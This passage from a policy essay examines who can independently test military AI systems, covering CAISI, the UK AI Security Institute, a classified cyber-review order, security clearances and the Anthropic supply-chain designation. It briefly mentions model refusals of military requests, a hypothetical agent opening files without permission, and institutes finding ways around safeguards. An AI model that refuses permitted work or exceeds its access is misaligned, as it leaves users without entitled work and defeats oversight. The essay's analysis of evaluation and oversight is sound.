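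Far fewer people would need clearances under this arrangement, but someone with a clearance would still have to compare the copy with the original and tell the outsiders how far they can trust it. That person should not work for the programme, because the programme office could otherwise hand over a copy without the embarrassing parts.

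## Classified testing by government AI institutes

Someone who checks a secret military system against the commercial model it was built from needs a clearance, a good understanding of language models and an employer other than the programme office. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has staff who nearly meet these requirements. It is outside the Defense Department, and its latest agreements with AI companies allow for testing in classified settings. But its main job is to find out what commercial models could do for an attacker, and no law protects it from the politicians who oversee it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with more money and staff.

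### How CAISI came to test for national security

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the civilian standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NSM-25, the 2024 White House memorandum that NSPM-11 has since replaced, set out the institute's role in national security. The memorandum divided AI testing by type of risk and by whether testers needed classified information.

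| Who tests | What they test for | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; models acting on their own | Unclassified |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Help with cyberattacks | Classified |
| Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency, the NNSA | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified |
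| Energy Department and others | Biological and chemical risks | Classified, starting with a plan and a pilot project |
| Any agency that might use an AI system for national security | Whether the system suits that use | Left to the agency |

The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two advanced models before their release, if the companies cooperated. The NNSA had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it would also test versions trained further to bring out dangerous abilities. Agencies that ran safety tests had 30 days to share the results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed. The institute could therefore have had the fullest picture of what these models could do, if its staff had the clearances to read the secret results.

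The last row of the table covers systems like Maven. NSM-25 explicitly excluded the institute from evaluating AI for the government's own national security use. The agency that will use a system knows the mission and holds the data, which is a reason to have it do the evaluation, but this again leaves the buyer evaluating its own purchase.

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office also joined. The members share experts and equipment, develop tests together and run joint red-team exercises. By May 2026 more than ten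 agencies were taking part.

The TRAINS taskforce's subjects include "conventional military capabilities". This more likely refers to what a commercial model could add to an enemy's ordinary forces than to weapons testing, since one of the taskforce's stated aims is to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Still, the taskforce brings CAISI's staff into contact with the office that runs Maven.

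On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the new agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in classified environments, a stronger claim than NIST's.

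When CAISI announced the new agreements, it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not say whether any of the evaluations were classified, and the total does not show how much classified testing has taken place since the announcement.

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses all 500 questions about making nerve gas, the evaluators learn that its safeguards work on those questions, but not whether it could answer them correctly without the safeguards. This matters because a criminal might find a way around the refusals, or steal the model and train them away. For a military system, evaluators would mainly want to test the exact version in service, with whatever safeguards it has. Results from a version with safeguards reduced or removed could mislead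 them about how often the one in service refuses an order or ignores a limit.

A chemistry benchmark from October 2026 is typical of CAISI's work. CAISI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, after the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as open to misuse. These results are useful to people concerned about poisons, but they don't measure whether a model can rank targets.

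### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that gave agencies other than CAISI the lead in testing the hacking abilities of new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the director of the NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The order required them to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but it does not mention CAISI.

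The same officials set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on this list, so the civilian testers have a formal say in designing the process but not in applying it.

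CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a copy of the order annotated by the think tank's researchers, includes two objections from Daniel Remler. He calls it "a mystery" that CAISI is not at least one of the leaders, and he thinks putting an intelligence agency in charge may send the wrong message to allies who want to use American technology. The choice of the NSA is easier to defend on technical grounds, because the agency knows a great deal about foreign hackers and its staff already have clearances and secure computers.

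The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can work with officials to choose those partners. The public release may come later. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, which some in the industry considered too long. The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

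The government can assess a company's model even if the company declines to hand it over. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can classify a model as covered without the developer's agreement, and that the developer may never see the assessment. Without the developer's help, however, the NSA would probably have to wait until the model was on sale and then test it with its safeguards in place.

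Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. They advise developers to prepare for classified evaluations by getting clearances for some of their own staff. Developers also know that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military use.

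The order has some large gaps. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model count as covered. The review does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

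James Sanders of CNAS finds the secrecy unusual because evaluators commonly hide their test questions but publish their methods and results, including for tests of hacking ability. A classified threshold gives officials more freedom to decide which models to cover, and everyone else has to trust them more.

The NSA also helps write the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the agencies make the final decision. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

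Using these centres is a good option for testing commercial models, but with a military system they would be judging the department that funds them. That funding can stop quickly, as the Institute for Defense Analyses found when the Defense Department cut its office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 2025.

### What officials have disclosed about the review

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported soon afterwards that the voluntary framework was ready, but the official it cited gave no details. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American products.

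The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and that models under review will run in secure environments. This information is second-hand and may be wrong in some details. None of these accounts names a model that the NSA has designated as covered.

The government intervened while officials were still designing the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export control order, and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Roughly 100 organisations had early access, and officials had not published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced hacking abilities, but objects that a developer can't tell in advance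 whether its model is covered, when the review must end or how to appeal.

She suggests that officials publish which capabilities trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. For example, they set public limits on the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The Defense Department could similarly publish a list of military uses, such as recommending targets, that require an independent test, without revealing how any particular system performed.

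Semafor's columnist is less worried because he thinks there isn't much to hide yet. He says the review mainly gives the government an early look at what is coming, which could help with both its defences and its own offensive hacking. He is probably right, but this also gives the NSA mixed motives, since it wants to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals and may want to use the tool itself.

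CAISI seems to have had little influence on the summer's decisions. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that the centre apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that its director had been briefed on the model's abilities. The decision came out of a contest between the president's advisers, senior officials and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

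### How independent CAISI is

CAISI is more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The companies don't choose its staff, and its budget comes from the government. It can also choose what to test for, as it did with chemistry, although a private company helped write the questions.

CAISI's main weakness in dealing with companies is that it depends on them for access. Companies provide models voluntarily, and one that disliked an evaluation could presumably provide less next time. CAISI cannot demand training records or the logs of a model's ordinary use.

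The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at only $10 million a year. Defense Secretary Hegseth expected to save 30 times that amount, $300 million a year, by cutting DOT&E. Even OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised where he had worked. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting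 director, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head.

A recent job at Anthropic is a conflict of interest for someone judging models from Anthropic and its rivals. The usual remedy would be to keep Burns out of decisions about his former employer. Many of the people who understand these models best have worked for a company that builds them, including CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason for Burns's removal. If so, a candidate's technical record will matter less than the White House's relations with the candidate's former employer.

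The president must give Congress reasons for dismissing DOT&E's director, but CAISI's director lacks even that protection. CAISI has no statute of its own. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for Congress to make it a permanent part of NIST, which would make it harder to abolish, but its director could still be easy to dismiss unless the law also protected the position. CAISI also does not control whether its assessments are published, since the administration stopped it from publishing them in June.

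### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the White House planned to take more direct control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI.

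On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told the AP this, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is difficult to check because there may be no written order showing who can instruct whom, or whether anyone outside the centre can change a finding.

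Critics quoted by the agency fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But the president wants American companies to dominate AI, and the people who now receive the centre's reports first would not welcome one that found a leading American model dangerous.

Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decision-makers. The summer's events support this argument, since CAISI had technical knowledge of the Anthropic model but only a marginal role in the decision. Moving three people into the White House could fix that faster than a law could.

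Both sides may well be right, because an adviser needs regular contact with the person making the decision, and an evaluator needs to be able to report a bad result without losing the job. CAISI could fill both roles if its test staff stayed at NIST with a protected director and a fixed budget, and a separate person took the results to the White House. The arrangement that Reuters and the Associated Press describe gives CAISI close contact with the White House but does not protect its evaluators.

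An evaluator's independence from the White House matters even more for military AI than for commercial models. The president commands the armed forces and has ordered them to adopt AI quickly, so an evaluator who reports to the White House is not independent of the body that uses the system.

### The United Kingdom's institute

UK AISI has far more resources than CAISI. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If both ratios assume a CAISI budget of $10 million, UK AISI's budget is between about $60 million and $80 million a year. The two estimates could differ because of exchange rates or because they count different years.

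UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and developers take part in its tests voluntarily. Levi and colleagues nevertheless consider the British government's role in testing more established than the American government's. The institute's influence seems to come from its skill and connections, because it contributes to the work of regulators and of agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

UK AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These links should make it easier for the institute to hire people who can work with secrets and to get the government to consider its results, but this kind of closeness worries CAISI's critics. The British case suggests that an institute can have direct access to the head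 of government and keep producing useful work, though UK AISI hasn't yet faced a government determined to silence it.

UK AISI's larger budget seems to help it find more weaknesses. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, because developers decide what goes in the reports and CAISI may have passed on findings privately. Anthropic has previously credited both institutes with finding ways around its safeguards.

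### Testing a system as soldiers use it

Both institutes mainly test commercial models for dangerous abilities. NIST's announcements about TRAINS and the May 2026 agreements mention no evaluation of a system in military service, and neither does Transformer's account of UK AISI's work. An institute could still have tested a military system in secret, or helped a defence agency to do so, though CAISI's original instructions excluded this work.

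The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* explains that NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, so those instructions and the explicit exclusion no longer apply. But the new memorandum gives CAISI no role, and CAISI is not a party to the contracts through which Nguyen and Horowitz expect agencies to get assurance from vendors. CAISI could probably test part of Maven if the Defense Secretary invited it, but it could not insist on doing so.

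Some of CAISI's existing work would apply to military systems, because a military version of a commercial model probably shares many of the original's weaknesses. CAISI could pass warnings to the Chief Digital and AI Office through TRAINS. But developers give CAISI the model without Maven's instructions, documents, logs or operators, so CAISI could not find out how often a weakness causes problems in Maven.

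Testing also gets harder when a model acts as an agent and carries out a task in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to check agents' safety, even when they book a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct and can miss a serious mistake along the way. In a targeting system, an agent might recommend the right building after searching files it had no permission to open, and evaluators would need a record of its steps to find out.

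A mandate for military testing would need to let CAISI choose which systems to test and examine them as soldiers use them, with access to the logs. Someone outside the programme office would have to settle disputes over need-to-know, and the department would have to respond to the findings in writing. A presidential memorandum could order most of this, but a later president could cancel it, and NSM-25 lasted less than two years. A law would be more durable and could come with its own budget. UK AISI would need similar rights over British military systems, which its links with GCHQ would not provide.

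Testing military AI could damage CAISI's existing work with companies. Companies give CAISI their models with the safeguards off because they expect help in finding faults, and they might hand over less if a bad result could also lose them a Defense Department contract. Separate teams that were barred from sharing a company's confidential material with each other would reduce the risk, but they would be expensive for a centre with $10 million a year.

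Lending CAISI's staff to DOT&E would probably be cheaper. DOT&E has the legal access that CAISI lacks, but it needs CAISI's language-model experts. DOT&E could select the system, arrange access and sign the report, while CAISI's staff designed the tests of the language model. The two offices could start with a single system, and Congress could pay for the extra staff without creating a new agency.

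## Security clearances and who controls them

DOT&E and CAISI are government offices, so they can request clearances for their own staff. An outsider, such as a computer science professor at an American university who agrees to audit the language model in Maven, needs a sponsor to request one. The executive branch makes the final decisions on sponsorship, clearance and need-to-know, and courts rarely interfere.

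### From the invitation to the first test

The professor's university may also need a clearance. A facility clearance makes an organisation eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the federal rules for contractors in 32 CFR Part 117, bars employees from seeing any classified information until their organisation has this clearance. An organisation cannot apply for itself. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the organisation must need access for a legitimate government requirement. For Maven, the obvious sponsors are the Chief Digital and AI Office, which owns the platform, and Palantir, which built it, so both have a stake in what the professor finds.

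The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles applications for facility clearances. After DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the sponsored organisation has 20 days to submit its governing documents, an ownership chart, a security agreement and a certificate about foreign interests, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The organisation's senior manager and security officers also need their own clearances. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones on a jobs site, reports that DCSA returns 67 percent of applications as incomplete and publishes no processing time. Universities that do much defence research often have a facility clearance already.

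Two arrangements could shorten this by months. Permission to see secrets is separate from permission to store them, so the university would not have to build a secure room if the professor worked in the sponsor's. The professor could also work as a self-employed consultant, in which case DCSA decides whether a facility clearance is necessary. Under either arrangement, though, the professor would be working in a room, and on computers, that the audited body controls.

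Investigators then look into the professor's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and may interview friends and neighbours. A February 2026 GAO report, cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, found that initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. For contractors' staff, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025. Both sources exclude the slowest 10 percent of cases, which could easily include an academic with colleagues in a dozen countries.

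These figures are unreliable. When GAO checked the timeliness data that agencies report, it found that 86 percent of the figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. A 20 percent error in the 227-day wait would be about 45 days. The trend is clearer, since GAO also found that Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that DCSA is speeding up checks by having AI make small decisions and pass them to a human. That would help a lot if it holds up, but the claim comes from the agency itself.

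The government can also grant access faster when it wants to. In January 2025 the president authorised interim Top Secret access for new White House staff for up to six months while their investigations continued. A sponsor that wanted an audit quickly could press for similar access for the auditors.

After the professor gets a clearance, Maven's owner still has to agree that the professor needs to know how the system works. The professor also signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. People who receive intelligence from especially sensitive sources sign a second agreement. It requires them to submit any writing that might draw on that intelligence to the agency before they show it to a publisher or to any colleague without a clearance. The agency promises an answer within 30 working days. The duty to submit work for this prepublication review continues after the audit ends, so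 the professor might have to submit a textbook chapter on testing language models ten years later.

### Foreign researchers and foreign-owned bodies

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. A foreign citizen with a rare and necessary skill can receive a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret. Many of the people who understand language models best are foreign citizens, including a large share of the graduate students who would do much of the work in an academic audit. A professor conducting an audit might therefore have to do it without most members of the laboratory.

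An organisation can get a facility clearance only if it is organised under US law and located in US territory. UK AISI would therefore have to work through an agreement between the US and UK governments. An American company with a foreign owner can qualify if it limits the owner's influence, but it may wait longer for access to the most restricted information. The agency that controls nuclear weapons data, communications security information or intelligence from sensitive sources also has to agree to give the company access, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system. Universities don't have foreign owners, but overseas campuses and foreign research funding could still prolong their review.

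These bars are understandable, because a foreign government can threaten a researcher's family in that country. But they also shrink the pool of evaluators, and a larger share of those left will have worked for the Defense Department or its contractors.

### What courts will and won't review

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a civilian employee lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance. He appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could not judge whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance unless Congress had clearly authorized it to do so. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that the Court saw such a decision as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, which belongs to the agency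 with the expertise.

Lower courts have applied *Egan* broadly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 ruling on Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years. After the 2020 election, she told her supervisor that it had involved irregularities, and the FBI suspended her clearance within a month. The FBI argued that she had repeated conspiracy theories and might be open to manipulation. She alleged political retaliation. The judge called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case because he could not examine them without reviewing the clearance decision.

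A decent argument for this deference is that a judge who wrongly restores a spy's access could do enormous damage, whereas a wrongful revocation usually means one person loses a job. But if that person is an evaluator, the public may also lose its only independent check on a weapon.

The law on publication comes from *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review, but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still let the government take his profits because he had broken the agreement.

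An academic paper earns almost nothing, so a professor would worry far less about losing the profits than about losing the clearance, or being prosecuted if the paper did contain a secret. But a professor could challenge a deletion in court somewhat more easily than a revoked clearance. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that judges should check for themselves whether the CIA had properly classified the passages it cut, though with deference to its explanation.

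### Clearances as leverage since 2025

The second Trump administration has used clearances against opponents far more openly than its predecessors. In March 2025 it revoked the clearances of 15 to 20 people, depending on the count, including former President Joe Biden. In August it revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, some of whom had worked on the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he’ll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026).

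Employers have come under pressure too. Chris Krebs led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in 2020 and publicly vouched for the security of that year's election. A presidential memorandum of 9 April 2025 revoked his clearance and suspended those of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company within days. A second memorandum that day took similar action against Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, and people with clearances at the University of Pennsylvania. A university that lends a professor to a military audit therefore has to consider whether its other researchers' clearances could be suspended if the report offends the administration.

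The administration also targeted law firms that had investigated the president, sued him or represented his opponents. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* describes orders to remove the firms' clearances and cancel their government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the lower courts. The government prepared to drop its appeals in March 2026, then decided to continue them.

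Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance in the March 2025 order and sued that May. A district judge ruled for him in December, and he got his access back in January 2026. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* covers the appeal hearing, where his lawyer argued that *Egan* did not apply in the usual way. The president had made the decision himself and told agencies to carry it out, with no notice, investigation, individual review or chance to appeal. On this argument, a court could object to the missing process without deciding whether Zaid was trustworthy.

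The D.C. Circuit heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May 2026. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said courts could not review a revocation even if the president made it because of someone's race, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe. He named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies. The court still seems to be considering the cases. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that on 19 November Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, speculated about a Supreme Court appeal if the judges disagreed.

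Most of these people were politicians, lawyers or intelligence officials, so their cases are only indirect evidence about what would happen to someone who tests weapons. The case of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, is closer. He told newspapers that he was worried about how quickly the government had modified a jet from Qatar for the president's use. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Kendall had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about the aircraft. Kendall denies the accusation. Zaid, who also represents Kendall, told Military Times (*Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026) that the department had not specified the information and had not contacted Kendall apart from the post. Outsiders can't tell whether the department is right about the leak, but other experts who think a military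 system isn't ready will have noticed what happened to Kendall.

A sponsor who wants to get rid of an auditor can let the contract expire, which is much quieter than revoking a clearance. Under the contractor rules, DCSA can end a facility clearance administratively once the organisation no longer needs access, and the organisation must then return or dispose of all its classified material. If the Chief Digital and AI Office let the professor's contract expire, the professor would lose both the access and the audit notes without anyone having to make an accusation.

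### The Anthropic designation

The Defense Department has also put pressure on a supplier, Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract and was the first developer to put a frontier model on the department's classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

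Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
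| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the failed contract negotiation |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The department doubts the reliability of Anthropic's models because the company trains restrictions into them, and commanders don't want software that might refuse an order during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises two incidents that the government cited. In one, Claude refused questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would breach the company's terms of use. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

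Anthropic argues that it enforced its contract openly and in good faith, and that the government punished it for speaking out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had written the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm commentary critical of the ruling, points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals and that the government kept using its models after the designation. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials objected in a brief that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal finding, which suggests to them that the reasons came afterwards.

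A cleared evaluator could have improved this argument considerably by measuring how often Claude refuses legitimate military requests. A test of 3,000 realistic requests with no wrongful refusals would support a rate below 0.1 percent. The reported evidence consists of incidents and includes no failure rate. The judges didn't need one because they asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable.

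On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld stays in force.

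The designation matters for evaluation, even though it is not a clearance decision and Anthropic is a vendor, not an evaluator. Auditors need vendors to provide model weights and training records, and vendors now have more reason to please the department. Vendors are also easier to replace. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the department went from one approved frontier vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight. A vendor that helps an auditor document what its model refuses to do could give the department a reason to exclude it.

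### How auditors come to side with the audited

Even if nobody threatens the professor, a sponsored auditor may go easy on the sponsor, a problem economists call capture. This is partly because the professor depends on the programme office for access this year and probably for another contract next year, and a harsh report puts both at risk.

The other part is a gradual change of outlook, which can affect even someone with no financial interest. After two years in the same secure room, the professor knows the developers, understands why they took each shortcut, and has read intelligence about enemies who take more shortcuts. The professor can't check these impressions with colleagues who lack clearances. A miss rate that seemed alarming on the first day may come to seem normal. Selection adds to the effect, because researchers who distrust the military are less likely to accept lifelong review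 of their writing.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives some idea of how much it matters when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had some factories use randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team would recheck some of their readings. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also cut their pollution.

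The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a classified model, because rechecking the model would require a second team with clearances. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, which suggests that better arrangements can improve audits a lot even if the auditors are no better.

Closeness has benefits too, since it was soldiers working alongside Maven's developers who noticed its trouble with changing weather.

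### Loosening the sponsor's hold

The best working example of outsiders who have clearances but aren't chosen by the agency under review is at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance. The court used to hear almost entirely from the government. Since 2015 the law has required its judges to keep a list of at least five outside lawyers and other experts who are eligible for clearances, and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. In 2018 three of these lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful. The judge largely agreed. In 2019 a review court upheld the part of his ruling about missing records, and the government released both opinions with redactions.

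These lawyers needed clearances from the executive and still won cases against it, so dependence on the government for clearance doesn't always make people timid. The judges chose the lawyers and could reject the FBI's rules. Military AI has no equivalent. The department doesn't have to ask a judge before it uses a targeting system, so a court could keep a list of evaluators but would have no cases to assign them to.

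Congress is a more plausible sponsor. It already has investigators with clearances at GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term and does not answer to the president. The executive would still grant the clearances and decide who needs to see which information, but *Egan* left open the possibility that Congress could authorise review of clearance decisions. A law could require the department to give written reasons before revoking an evaluator's clearance, notify the defence committees, and allow a hearing before people outside the department. Such a law might not survive a court challenge, because the government regards control over clearances as the president's own constitutional power. But in May the government's lawyer named new legislation as a remedy.

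Sponsorship by another agency would be quicker to arrange. Under the contractor rules, agencies generally accept each other's facility clearances without a second review, so the Energy or Commerce Department could sponsor the university. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government on secret matters, shows why a second sponsor is useful. In 2002 DARPA dropped JASON after the group refused to accept members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took it on. When the Defense Department ended JASON's main contract in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as its sponsor. But all of these sponsors answer to the same president, so a second one can protect a group from an annoyed programme office but does little to protect it from the White House.

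Fixed terms would stop a sponsor from punishing an unfavorable report by not renewing the contract, particularly if nobody could serve twice. If a term begins on appointment and the clearance takes 227 days, the wait takes up nearly a third of a two-year term and about an eighth of a five-year one. Starting the term on the first day of access would avoid this loss. Much longer terms, however, would give the auditor more time to adopt the department's outlook.

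A standing pool deals with the delay better because its members would already have clearances. It also makes random assignment possible. If a lottery picked three evaluators from a pool of 30, a programme office could not choose lenient evaluators, and no evaluator would depend on a particular office for the next job. The reserve of experts in NSPM-11 could become such a pool, but agencies decide when to call on it. The pool would also need steady work, since the contractor rules tie a facility clearance to a current need for access to classified information.

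The money should come from outside the programme being tested, as it did in Gujarat. This is probably the easiest change, because Congress can give a test fund its own line in the defence budget without settling any constitutional question.

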